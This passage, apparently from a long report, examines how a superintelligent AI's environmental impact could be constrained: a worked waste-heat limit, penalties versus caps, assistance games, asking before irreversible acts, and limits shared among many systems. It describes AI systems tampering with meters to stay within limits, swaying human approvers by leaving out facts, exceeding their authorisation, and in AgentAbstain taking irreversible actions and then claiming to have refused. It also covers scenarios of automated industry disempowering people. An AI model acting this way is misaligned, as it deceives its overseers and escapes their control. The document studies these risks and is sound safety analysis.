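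Some proposals already connect AI with planetary boundaries. *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence* (Gaffney and colleagues, 2025) called for people to develop and use AI in ways that keep the planet stable. In June 2026 a white paper by Johan Falk, Owen Gaffney and others applied the idea to hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres.

Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *New White Paper Calls on AI Hyperscalers to Align with Planetary Limits* (2026) lists three expectations for companies. They should power AI with clean energy and help expand its supply faster than AI's demand grows. They should use resources more efficiently and disclose their emissions. They should also favour applications that could cut emissions by billions of tonnes.

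The proposals ask companies to act but don't legally require them to. They are also written for firms that answer to customers and governments, while a superintelligence pursuing a proxy goal might answer to neither. Disclosure is probably their most useful contribution to fixed limits, because nobody can check a worldwide total without knowing what each company adds to it.

### A heat limit written out in full

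Waste heat is a good test of the approach because its physics is simple. Suppose people decide that all the energy used on Earth may add at most 0.1 W/m² of heat. The Earth's surface is 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, so this allows 5.1 × 10^13 watts, or 51 terawatts (TW). People already use about 20 TW. With climate feedbacks, the full 51 TW would eventually warm the planet by about 0.09°C, roughly as much as human activity now warms it in three years.

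The number 0.1 is not yet a specification. A verifier would also need at least the following:

- **Quantity:** the heat that activity on Earth adds, averaged over the whole surface and each calendar year. It includes heat from fuel and nuclear plants, the extra sunlight that dark solar panels absorb, and the heat that satellites radiate downwards.
- **Time horizon:** ten years, after which the system must stop unless the verifier has approved a new plan.
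- **Probability:** at least 99.9% that no year exceeds the limit.
- **Allowance for error:** half of the remaining 0.1% for mistakes in estimating the heat, and half for faults in the world model.

If H(t) is the added heat in year t, the requirement is

P(H(t) ≤ 0.1 W/m² for every t from 1 to 10) ≥ 0.999

Allowing for error in the heat estimates uses up a surprising amount of the budget. Suppose the estimates have a standard error of 10% and the errors follow a bell curve. The true figure will exceed the estimate by more than a third about once in 2,000 cases. To keep the risk of exceeding 51 TW that low, the plan must aim for no more than 51 ÷ 1.33, or about 38 TW.

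This leaves about 18 TW above today's use, and less if people's use grows. Nuclear power adds three watts of heat per watt of electricity, so it could supply 6 TW of electricity within that margin. Solar panels add 1.5 watts, so they could supply 12 TW, more than three times the world's present electricity use. Data centres used an average of about 0.055 TW in 2025. If their use doubled every year, they would reach the limit after almost seven years on nuclear power or almost eight on solar.

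The other half of the error allowance covers errors in the model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps will be safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

| Chance each year that the model is wrong | Safe for 1 year | Safe for 10 years | Safe for 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
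| 1 in 100 | 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 99.995% | 99.95% | 99.75% |

The heat specification needs the last row, because it allows a 1-in-2,000 chance of model failure over ten years. Nobody could justify so small a chance for a model of the whole climate. That figure is more believable for total heat, because energy is conserved and the main danger is overlooking a power source.

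Replacing one 50-year approval with fifty one-year approvals would improve the last column only if people corrected the model between approvals and the harm from a mistake stopped when they switched the machines off. Both conditions are realistic for heat.

This specification limits only the average over the whole planet, so the system could still release all 18 TW over an area the size of Egypt. That would be about 18 W/m² there, far more than the 1.2 W/m² that warmed whole regions by about half a degree in Flanner's simulations. People would have to add limits for each region.

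### A limit compared with a penalty

Designers could also use a penalty to target the same 18 TW. Suppose the system releases q terawatts of heat, its work earns b points per terawatt, and the penalty is λq². Its score is then bq − λq², which is highest at q = b/(2λ). The designers expect b to be 1, so they set λ to 1/36, which puts the highest score at 18 TW. A hard limit forbids anything above 18 TW.

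| Points earned per terawatt, b | Heat with the penalty | Heat with the hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 TW | 18 TW |
| 1 | 18 TW | 18 TW |
| 10 | 180 TW | 18 TW |

If the system invents a way to get ten times as much from each terawatt, the penalty lets it release ten times the heat. Together with people's present use, that makes 200 TW, almost four times the worldwide limit. A superintelligence is likely to make such inventions, which its designers could not have predicted when they chose λ. The hard limit is safer in this case, but it wastes energy when the work is worth little, because the system will still use all 18 TW for a tiny gain.

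The economist Martin Weitzman studied the same choice for taxes and caps on pollution in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Broadly, a cap does better than a tax where damage rises steeply with more pollution, and worse where damage rises gently. A few extra terawatts do little harm but hundreds could do serious harm, so designers could combine a penalty for small departures from the plan with a hard limit on larger ones.

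A penalty and a fixed limit also give the system different reasons to cheat. Under a penalty, the system always gains by making its heat look smaller. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by going further. A system that needs only 10 TW would then have no reason to tamper with the meters, but one that has reached the limit of 18 TW and could use more would have a strong reason. If the limit covered everyone's heat, the system could also make room for more of its own by shutting down people's power stations. The specification would therefore have to give the system its own share and protect the energy that people use.

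### Missing variables

As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a system that maximises output within a list of limits will sacrifice whatever the list omits.

A superintelligence could stay within the planetary boundaries and still harm the environment. Scientists normally leave waste heat out of radiative forcing, so a hundredfold rise in energy use could add 4 W/m² of heat without directly changing any of the boundaries' control variables. The list also has no limits for oxygen, air pressure or sunlight. These omissions are reasonable for today's industries, which barely affect such things, but a superintelligence's industry might affect them much more.

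The list of boundaries may be incomplete even for today's world. According to Globaïa, a November 2026 paper in *Science* by Su, Rockström and colleagues proposed limits for ice sheets, sea ice, snow and frozen ground. They considered adding these to the existing climate, water or land boundaries but concluded that none of those captured the role of ice. Sea ice covered 16.5 million square kilometres in 2024, below the proposed minimum of 19.8 million.

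One reply is to limit something that nearly every industry needs, such as energy. The heat limit would restrain mining, transport and construction without a separate rule for each. It would do much less to prevent harm from potent substances. For example, releasing 160 million tonnes of carbon tetrafluoride, a greenhouse gas, would trap another 1 W/m². Even if each kilogram took 50 million joules to make, the energy released by burning a kilogram of natural gas, an industry using 18 TW could make all of it in about five days.

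Another reply is to forbid by default. Dalrymple and colleagues describe conservative specifications, which are stricter than safety requires but easier to state. For example, a rule could ban the release of any substance not on an approved list, so an unfamiliar gas would fail the check before anybody knew what it did. This would protect much better than a list of known dangers, but it would also block many harmless inventions. It would not cover new effects of approved substances, such as ordinary nitrogen and oxygen reacting in the presence of a new catalyst.

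### All the limits at once

People rarely push every variable to its limit at the same time. Factories differ, and many stop well short of what the law allows. A system that maximises output has no reason to stop short. If more heat, land and water would each raise its output, its best plan will use as much of each as it is allowed.

Limits that are safe individually may be dangerous in combination. Clearing reduces the amount of warming the Amazon can withstand, so a plan could comply with both a 3°C warming limit and a separate limit that allowed heavy clearing, yet still destroy the forest. Down To Earth reports that pressure on one planetary boundary can affect others.

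The verifier could check whether control variables that are each within their limits would cause harm in combination. If each of the 13 variables is either at its normal value or at its limit, there are 2^13, or 8,192, combinations, and a computer could run a simple model of every one. People could then lower the limits until even the worst combination was safe, or set joint limits, such as allowing less warming where more land is cleared. This would work well if the model captures how the variables interact, but the Earth has never been in most of those states, so scientists would have few observations to test the model against.

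A related problem is that a measure stops being reliable once people or machines aim at it (Goodhart's law). For example, the boundary for haze limits the difference between the two hemispheres, so a system could stay within it by polluting both equally. Limits on what people breathe would be harder to meet while still causing harm.

### Limits that people have already exceeded

Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026) gives current readings of 426 ppm of carbon dioxide and 3.1 W/m² of radiative forcing, both well above the limits. If the specification required the planet to be within every boundary, even a plan to do nothing would fail. The verifier would then either block every plan or approve only those that repaired the damage in time.

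Repair would need planetary engineering. Returning to 350 ppm would mean removing about 590 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and more as the ocean released some of what it has absorbed. Reflective particles would cut the forcing much sooner, but only while the spraying continued. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is an AI that designs climate interventions. Its specification, to keep the climate stable and the ecosystem healthy, is sensible but still far from a formula.

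A specification could instead count only the harm the system adds. Ammann describes specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to the system doing nothing. This would let the system do useful work on a damaged planet. It would also bring back the problem of choosing a baseline, including the risk that the system offsets a lasting harm with a temporary fix.

The simplest rule would forbid any addition to a variable that is already over its limit. Under this rule, the limestone plan would have to include capturing its carbon dioxide. A superintelligence could probably afford the equipment, so the rule might be acceptable, but enforcing it requires measurements that scientists do not always have. Correio do Estado's *Sinal de alerta global* reports that scientists cannot track three of the seven exceeded boundaries from year to year, because the data come from different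 periods. An industry that doubled every year could do great damage before the next measurement.

The boundaries mark where risk starts to rise, not where the planet becomes uninhabitable. Eight billion people live on a planet that has crossed seven of them. For climate, *Planetary Health Check 2025* (Arcadia Foundation, 2025) places a second line, marking high risk, at 1.5 W/m². How much of that risk to accept, and who should bear it, are political choices that no verifier can make.

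### Proofs about models

A proof shows what follows from the world model, so a plan can pass the check and still do harm if the model is wrong. Early models of the ozone layer left out the reactions on polar clouds, so the emissions that opened the ozone hole could have passed a check based on those models.

Mathematical proof has worked well for software. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. But people can know all the rules of software because they design it, whereas they have to discover the rules of the atmosphere. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of physical laws would not be enough, because a molecule's toxicity depends on details of human cells that those laws alone do not supply.

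Supporters of this view have several replies to the charge that the world is too complex to model. A model can include its own uncertainty, so that a weaker model gives a weaker guarantee. It can also allow for every way people might behave, without predicting what they will do. Every other approach to safety also relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least lets others examine its assumptions. These are good reasons to write a model down, although people still have to decide how much uncertainty to include, and they may not know what they have missed.

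They also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity must live in a world that can be modelled accurately. This is persuasive for a system that tries to seize power, because its plan depends on predicting how people will respond, but it is much weaker for side effects. A system can predict its steel output very well without modelling the ozone layer, since nothing in the ozone layer affects how much steel it makes. So if a system accurately models what it is trying to achieve, that is no evidence that it accurately models what it might damage.

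Monitoring can catch some of these errors. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest comparing the model's predictions with observations while the system runs, and handing control to a simpler backup if the two diverge. The handover could prevent most of the harm from waste heat, but it would not remove carbon tetrafluoride that had already escaped.

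## The view that the system should ask before irreversible acts

A list of fixed limits protects only what its writers thought to include. Russell, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others have proposed systems that treat every instruction as incomplete. Such a system would be unsure what people want, so it would leave things as they are or ask, and it would be most careful with acts nobody could undo. In Russell's story, such a system would have worked out that the catalyst used up oxygen and asked whether people minded before starting the reaction.

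*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggests that the system should start by assuming that a random change is more likely to be bad than good, because the present world already suits people. It would then need strong evidence of a benefit before making any large change, even if nobody had told it what to protect.

The system would have to aim at satisfying people's values, though it would not have to know them at the start. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that present methods can reliably give a system this aim.

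### Assistance games

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine that share one payoff, the person's utility. The machine doesn't know what that utility is, so it starts with a probability for each possibility and updates these probabilities by watching what the person does. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues introduced the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

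In an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*, a woman values each paperclip at θ dollars and each staple at 1 − θ dollars, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then a machine makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If she makes two paperclips and the machine makes 90 more, she gains 92θ dollars. If she makes one of each and the machine makes 50 more of each, she gains $51 whatever θ is. She should therefore make two paperclips only if θ is above 51/92, or about 0.55, and by the same reasoning two staples only if θ is below about 0.45. The machine can then infer from her choice which of its three options suits her best.

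### What asking is worth

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) apply this model to a machine with an off switch. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to allow or stop it. They prove that if the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is better whenever the machine is unsure whether the plan would be good or bad for the person.

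Suppose the cement system is considering the fluoride plan, which leaks carbon tetrafluoride. The plan is worth 10 to people if they don't mind the gas and −40 if they do. Let p be the system's probability that they mind. Acting now is then worth 10(1 − p) − 40p. Asking first is worth 10(1 − p), because people would stop the plan if they minded.

| Probability p that people mind | Act now | Ask first | Gain from asking |
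|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 10% | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.1% | 9.95 | 9.99 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The gain from asking disappears as the system's doubt does. If waiting for an answer reduces the outcome's value by 0.1, the system stops asking once p falls below 0.25%. If the possible harm were larger, at −40,000, the system would keep asking until p fell below 1 in 400,000, but it would have to know that so large a harm was possible.

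Asking has value only if the system treats the answer as information about what people want. A machine that regarded being switched off as a random fault, rather than as evidence that people objected to its actions, would gain nothing by leaving its off switch working.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the system as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from, as a superintelligence would.

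### Treating a goal as evidence

A system can be too certain because it takes its stated goal literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the goal as evidence only about the situations its designer had in mind. They assume that a designer with true goal w* is more likely to write down a proxy goal w if it leads to good behaviour in the situations M that she considered:

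P(w | w*, M) ∝ exp(β × expected value, by w*, of the behaviour that w produces in M)

The number β measures how good she is at choosing goals. The system uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true goal, given the goal she wrote.

In the main example in "Inverse Reward Design", a designer tells a robot to reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass, but she doesn't think of lava. A goal that punishes lava and a goal that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour on every map she considered, so the robot cannot tell which one she meant. In tests on maps where 5% of the squares were lava, a robot that took the goal literally often drove into the lava, while one that used inverse reward design reliably avoided it in the simpler tests.

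Doubt alone did not produce this caution. Suppose the designers of the cement system considered only limestone kilns, so that the true value of leaking carbon tetrafluoride could equally well be −10, 0 or 10. The average is zero, so a system that maximised it would ignore the gas. The robots in the experiment planned for the worst plausible goal, which here is −10, and a cement system that did the same would avoid the leak. It would also avoid new things that were good for people, such as a giant pot of gold, the example Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give. They expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential.

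The method also depends on the system recognising that a situation is new. The robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target. A cement system whose instruments sorted all air into "clean" and "high in carbon dioxide" could classify air containing carbon tetrafluoride as clean.

### What the present world reveals

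A system would have fewer questions to ask if it could infer some of people's preferences from its surroundings. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have already arranged the world partly to suit themselves. If a fragile vase is still standing in a busy room, people have probably been walking around it. Their algorithm simulates how someone with a given set of preferences would have acted in the past, then looks for the preferences that make the present state most likely.

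The new algorithm was tested in several small artificial worlds. In one, a toy train runs around a track. A robot with a penalty for any change broke the train to keep it in one place, while the new algorithm left it running. In another, the train needs a fresh battery. Impact penalties treated the use of a battery as damage, but the new algorithm inferred that it should replace the next battery, because one was already gone and the train was still running.

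The algorithm failed when the vase stood where the person had no reason to walk. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing about her preferences from its survival and broke it.

People gave up useful chemicals to save the ozone layer, so its survival is evidence that they value it. But people have never been able to use up a quarter of the Earth's oxygen, so its presence is no evidence of how much they value it. The same is true of sunlight and the Earth's orbit. Inferring what people value from the state of the world is therefore least informative about things that only a superintelligence could change.

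The system might also misinterpret changes people have made. In the battery test, the algorithm could hardly distinguish wanting the train to run from disliking batteries. A system that saw carbon dioxide rising for two centuries might conclude that people wanted more of it, although most of them only wanted energy.

### When a physical change is irreversible

People could reverse almost any physical change with enough time and energy, so a rule about irreversible acts needs limits on both. An act could count as irreversible if returning the affected quantity to its earlier range would take longer than a set time T, even with spending up to a set limit C.

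| Change | Time to return if people only stop the cause | What a faster return would take |
|---|---|---|
| Surface warming from waste heat | begins to cool within months | little; the main delay is heat stored in the ocean |
| Stratospheric particles | one to two years | no practical method |
| Carbon dioxide | centuries to millennia | filtering about 1,500 tonnes of air per tonne removed |
| Carbon tetrafluoride | about 50,000 years | filtering nearly 4 billion tonnes of air per tonne removed |
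| Extinction of a species | never | no known method |

Suppose a filtering plant's fans use 100 joules to move each kilogram of air. At today's concentration, removing as much carbon tetrafluoride as the fluoride plan leaks in a year would then take about 2 × 10^20 joules, even if the filters caught every molecule. That is more than a quarter of the energy people use in a year. If T were ten years and C were the value of the cement works, the system would need permission for the fluoride plan.

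The rule would also have to cover lasting harm from temporary changes, such as deaths from smoke. Its threshold would have to apply to the combined effect of a system's acts, since otherwise the system could release the gas one gram at a time without ever reaching it.

A system can learn from experience which acts are reversible. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites research by Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) in which agents learned this from the order in which they observed events. A robot could learn this way that broken vases do not mend themselves. But the lifetime of carbon tetrafluoride in the air has to be estimated from chemistry, because nobody has observed the gas for 50,000 years.

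### What waiting is worth

Environmental economists have studied irreversible acts since the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits can overvalue an irreversible act. If people will learn more later, waiting lets them use what they learn. Economists call this gain option value, or quasi-option value to distinguish it from related ideas.

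Suppose a system is considering releasing a catalyst that would return the sea to its earlier acidity. The benefit would be worth 10 in the first year and 90 over all later years. There is a 40% chance that the catalyst would also destroy oxygen, which would do harm worth 200, and nobody could stop the reaction. A year of laboratory work would show whether the catalyst would destroy oxygen.

| Choice | Expected value |
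|---|---|
| Release now | 100 − 0.4 × 200 = 20 |
| Study for a year, then release only if safe | 0.6 × 90 = 54 |
| Release now, if people could stop the reaction after a year and repair the harm | 10 + 0.6 × 90 = 64 |

Releasing the catalyst now looks worthwhile because its expected value is above zero, but waiting a year to study it is worth 34 more, or 54 in total. A year's delay without study would be worth only 90 − 80 = 10, so the option value is 54 − 10 = 44. If people could repair the harm, releasing the catalyst immediately would be best, because they would learn the same thing and still have the first year's benefit.

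Before an irreversible act, a cautious system would need both to wait for research and to ask people, because the two supply different information. Suppose it were considering a catalyst that could make the seas healthier but might destroy oxygen in the air. Researchers could test whether the catalyst destroys oxygen, but only the people affected could decide how much breathlessness they would accept for healthier seas.

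### Rules for today's systems

AI companies' written rules already include a mild version of this idea. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, calls for extra care with acts that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In one of its examples, a user asks a model to "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files. The model should work out which of its acts depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. If two of the highest-level rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

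OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) summarises the Spec's guidance on side effects. Models should minimise irreversible acts, keep their actions proportionate to the task, avoid bad surprises and favour reversible methods. They should balance these aims against finishing the task quickly and well. This makes the guidance closer to an impact penalty than to a requirement for permission, because a valuable enough task could outweigh the caution.

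Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks for special caution before potentially destructive acts. It says the moment before such an act is when stopping for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. For long tasks, it also suggests ways to reduce the time lost to waiting, such as making choices clear and reversible so that work can continue.

These documents describe intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec and that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons. Such a model might behave differently in situations that its training did not cover, which would include nearly any decision about the atmosphere.

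### Whether agents ask in practice

Current agents often act when they should ask. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the researchers told every model to ask a short question if a request was ambiguous. One task was to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when her thread contained two emails with that subject. Gemini 3.1 Pro went ahead without asking on 20% of such tasks, the lowest share of any model, and DeepSeek V3.2 did so on 62.2%, the highest.

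Models acted without asking in 10.6% of cases when the ambiguous item stood largely alone, but in 76.1% when it belonged to a connected structure, such as an email thread or a recurring meeting. The two groups contained different tasks, so the connections may not be the only cause. The result is still discouraging for planetary projects, where nearly everything is connected to something else.

On tasks with clear instructions, 4.1% of the runs that achieved the goal included a change the user had not authorised. That rate might be tolerable for office work, but not for actions that could permanently alter the atmosphere.

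*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents recognise when they should not act at all, including cases where the reason to stop appears only after they have begun. Some agents carried out an irreversible act and then claimed to have refused, so a person who read only the final message would think the safeguard had worked.

Training might fix this, but it has to teach models directly to ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* found that none of its trained variants learned to ask on new tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant. It concludes that models need positive examples of asking, which agrees with earlier research. In real incidents in 2026, agents also went beyond what they were authorised to do.

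### Consequences people cannot judge

Permission protects people only if they understand what they are agreeing to. If chemists had asked the public in 1930 whether they could release chlorofluorocarbons, the sensible answer would have been yes. The gases did not catch fire or poison people, and scientists did not discover the threat to the ozone layer until 1974.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that poor human judgement weakens the case for asking. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. In the cement example, suppose people give the wrong answer with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Asking beats acting only if

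40p(1 − e) > 10e(1 − p)

When p is 10%, asking is worthwhile as long as people are wrong less than about 31% of the time. That threshold falls to 4% when p is 1%, and to 0.4% when p is 0.1%. A fairly confident superintelligence could therefore conclude that people are wrong too often to be worth consulting, like the toddler in the car example.

Their own model of human error is more favourable because they assume that people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. This is reasonable for everyday choices, but the opposite may be true for new planetary technologies, since the largest consequences are often the least familiar.

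Supporters can reply that the system should ask people about outcomes, not chemistry. Most people could say whether they would accept a gas that warms the planet for 50,000 years in return for cheaper cement. Scientists and other AI systems could check whether the plan would have that effect, and people could refuse any plan that nobody outside the system could check. This is a good reply for harms that someone can foresee, but it would not have helped with chlorofluorocarbons in 1930, when nobody knew they would damage the ozone layer.

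The answer also depends on how the system asks and whom it asks. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that a system can shape the preferences and beliefs it is trying to learn, including by manipulation, and proposes limits on how far it may shift them. A system that gained from approval might describe the fluoride plan as adding 0.003 W/m² and leave out how long the gas lasts. Asking the wrong people would be just as bad. The owner of the cement works would get most of the profit and suffer very little of the warming, so permission for planetary changes would have to come from a body that represents everyone affected.

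### A system that becomes wrongly certain

In an assistance game, a system has reason to ask because it is unsure what people want, and it becomes less unsure as it learns. Once it has learned everything it expects to learn from people, it has nothing to gain by letting them stop it, which Yudkowsky calls the problem of fully updated deference. This would be harmless if the system had learned correctly. But if none of the possible goals it considered gave oxygen the right value, more evidence could make it confident in a wrong one.

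Even a long record of good plans could lead the system to stop asking. Suppose it uses a standard rule that puts the chance of a bad plan at 1/(n + 2) after n good plans in a row. After about 400 approvals, the chance falls below 0.25%, the level at which the system in the earlier example stops asking. But the next plan might use an unfamiliar gas, and 400 approvals of ordinary cement works are almost no evidence that such a plan is safe.

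Russell answers that a well-designed system would never rule out any preference that people might have, so some doubt would always remain. Inverse reward design also restores doubt in new situations. These measures help, but they don't guarantee enough doubt to make asking worthwhile. Requiring permission for every act above the irreversibility threshold, however confident the system is, would be a firmer solution. But that requirement would be a fixed limit, and it would have the weakness that Yudkowsky sees in limits a system doesn't itself value.

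### Approval as a habit

People who receive too many requests stop reading them. If a system sent 10,000 requests a day and each took five minutes to review, about 100 people would have to review them full time. Most of the requests would be harmless, so the reviewers would soon learn that approving a request was nearly always right.

A high threshold for irreversibility would reduce how often the system has to ask. The people in charge could also mix in plans they knew to be harmful and count how many the reviewers approved. If the reviewers rejected all of 100 such plans, their true rate of wrong approvals would probably be below 3%. In the cement example, that would make asking worthwhile if p were 1% and the reviewers rarely refused good plans, but not if p were 0.1%. The test would measure only how well the reviewers recognised the kinds of harm that somebody already knew to include.

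### The cost of not acting

Waiting can itself cause irreversible harm. A species can die out or an ice sheet can pass its tipping point while people review a plan to save it. Stopping partway through a task can also be dangerous, as when a robot is carrying a heavy box (an example from Amodei and colleagues) or a system is maintaining a reflective layer in the stratosphere.

The option value calculation can account for this. In the catalyst example, waiting a year is better if the delay loses less than about 67 of the total benefit of 100. If the sea were dying so fast that a year's delay would lose 80, releasing the catalyst at once would be better, even with a 40% chance of disaster. So the same reasoning that supports asking can also support risking harm to the air, if the system's estimate of the loss from delay is high enough. People should therefore check that estimate as carefully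 as the plan itself.

People can prepare for some emergencies by agreeing in advance what the system may do while it waits for an answer. It might maintain an existing particle layer without thickening it, or shade a threatened reef for one summer. These temporary measures would give people more time to decide the larger question. They would achieve much less if another system could release the catalyst in the meantime, because a year of study by one system protects the air only if the others also wait.

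## The view that limits must bind all AI systems together

The safeguards described so far mostly apply to one system at a time, so a thousand systems could each comply and still ruin the environment together. Supporters of shared limits would first decide how much total environmental change people can tolerate, then divide that amount among all the systems that contribute to it.

### A thousand systems within their limits

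Suppose a rule lets each AI system warm the planet by at most 0.005 K. Nobody could detect a change that small in temperature records, because the global average varies naturally by about 0.1 K from year to year. With climate feedbacks included, the rule allows each system about 3 terawatts (TW) of waste heat. If 1,000 systems use their full allowance, they all obey the rule, but together they release about 3,000 TW, 150 times as much as people do today, and eventually warm the planet by 5 K.

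A squared impact penalty can fail because it rewards a system for splitting itself up. If the penalty equals the square of the warming in kelvins, one system that causes 5 K of warming loses 25 points, but 1,000 systems that each cause 0.005 K lose only 0.025 points in total for the same total warming. Requiring systems to ask permission would not help if reviewers judged the 1,000 requests one at a time, because each would look harmless.

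Under a shared limit, people first set the total harm allowed from all AI systems, then divide it among them. If they allow AI to warm the planet by 1 K and there are 1,000 systems, each system gets 0.001 K. Anyone who builds another system has to obtain its allowance from the existing ones, since otherwise the total would grow with the number of systems.

Without such a limit, each system has a reason to go ahead even when all of them would be better off stopping. Suppose using its full allowance gains a system 1 point and does 3 points of damage, spread evenly over all 1,000 systems. The system bears only 0.003 points of that damage, so it gains 0.997 by going ahead, whatever the others do. When all of them go ahead, each gains 1 point and loses 3. The ecologist Garrett Hardin called this pattern the tragedy of the commons in 1968. If the damage falls on people instead of the systems, the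 systems have even less reason to stop.

Competition also shrinks careful companies' share of an industry. If careful companies grow by 10% a year and careless ones by 20%, and each group starts with half the industry, the careful companies will have 15% of it after 20 years.

### Industry that no longer needs people

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies the ways AI could harm whole societies, with a separate category for harms that nobody in particular is responsible for. (Andrew Critch is an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley.) Its real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes. People were able to reverse that damage.

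Their fictional example, the "production web", begins with software that advises managers. It works so well that companies let it run whole departments, and those that keep people in charge lose business to cheaper, faster rivals. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and freight then trade mostly with each other and with robot factories that can build almost anything. Together they can operate without buying from anyone else. Their goals are a mixture of profit, size and market share, copied from human business leaders. People benefit from cheap goods for years, and by the time they realise the companies no longer serve them, they are too dependent to stop them. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen.

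The loss of oxygen is the least believable part of the story because there is so much of it. Farmland and fresh water are far easier to use up. One could also object more generally that the companies would still have owners, and that governments could tax them or close them down. Critch and Russell point to the oil industry, which people built and now find very hard to regulate because oil companies interfere with the regulators. An automated industry could interfere in the same way much faster.

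In a later essay, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch argues that some industries, such as healthcare, farming and education, serve people but not machines. As long as these industries are rich and powerful, somebody has a commercial interest in keeping people alive. The same reasoning applies to air, because a factory that poisons its workers or customers today loses them, while an industry of machines that sold only to machines would lose neither if the air became unbreathable.

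Critch thinks there is about a 35% chance that people lose control of an early AI system and die out as a result, and a further 50% chance that gradual automation leads to extinction through pollution, resource depletion or war. He expects extinction through gradual automation partly because he thinks 1 to 10% of people would tolerate machines replacing humanity, and they would gain power as automation progressed. These figures are his judgement rather than a model's output. A commenter replied that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction, so the harder problem may be getting them to agree that it is coming. Another asked how industries that serve people could keep their political influence without the economic power to back it. Critch answered that people must, almost by definition, keep some economic power to survive.

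### How people could lose their hold on resources

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose power without any AI system seizing it. Economies now serve people fairly well because they need people as workers and customers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. If AI does the work, wages will no longer be people's main source of income, and what the economy produces will depend less on what people want. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to citizens.

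In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich in absolute terms but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable.

For example, solar developers could outbid people for farmland. One person's share of the world's cropland rents for about $80 a year at average American prices. Solar panels on that land could generate 80 kilowatts, worth $35,000 a year at five cents per kilowatt-hour. Today nearly all of that would go to pay for the panels. If automated factories made panels ten times cheaper, while demand for computing kept the price of electricity up, a developer could offer over $30,000 a year for the land. A person without a large income could not match that. Empty desert would hold rents down as long as some was near enough to use, so this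 would happen only if the industry grew very large.

The same process has already happened on a small scale with memory chips. In December 2025 the American manufacturer Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers so it could supply more to data centres.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like this include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what new technologies do to their societies, and they organise, strike and change the law, so he thinks a slide into powerlessness without serious conflict is unlikely. This is a good reason to doubt any smooth path to disaster, but a weaker reason to expect a good result, because Kulveit and colleagues do allow for resistance. They argue that companies that profit from automation would use their wealth to influence the governments and public opinion that might stop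 it.

### Whether machines would remake the Earth

Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, who has presented Landry's reasoning to AI researchers, make the much stronger claim that a self-sustaining population of machines would eventually leave the Earth uninhabitable for biological life, whatever its builders intended and whatever controls they set. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of essays on the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can) is not to build it. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of Landry's argument for lay readers, likewise predicts the end of all carbon-based life.

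The theory assumes that machines will be able to make all their own parts indefinitely. This is plausible for a superintelligence, though no present industry comes close. Until machines can do this, people can stop them by withholding parts or labour.

The argument also assumes that the machines will vary, and that versions that copy themselves more will become more common. Random copying errors are a poor source of variation, because engineers can make them extremely rare. A system could keep nine copies of a trillion-bit design and settle each bit by majority vote. If each bit had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in each copy, the system could reproduce the design a billion times with about a one-in-eight-million chance of any error. But systems would also change their designs on purpose, and rival companies would make different choices. Selection among competitors is therefore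 much harder to rule out than drift within a single well-protected system.

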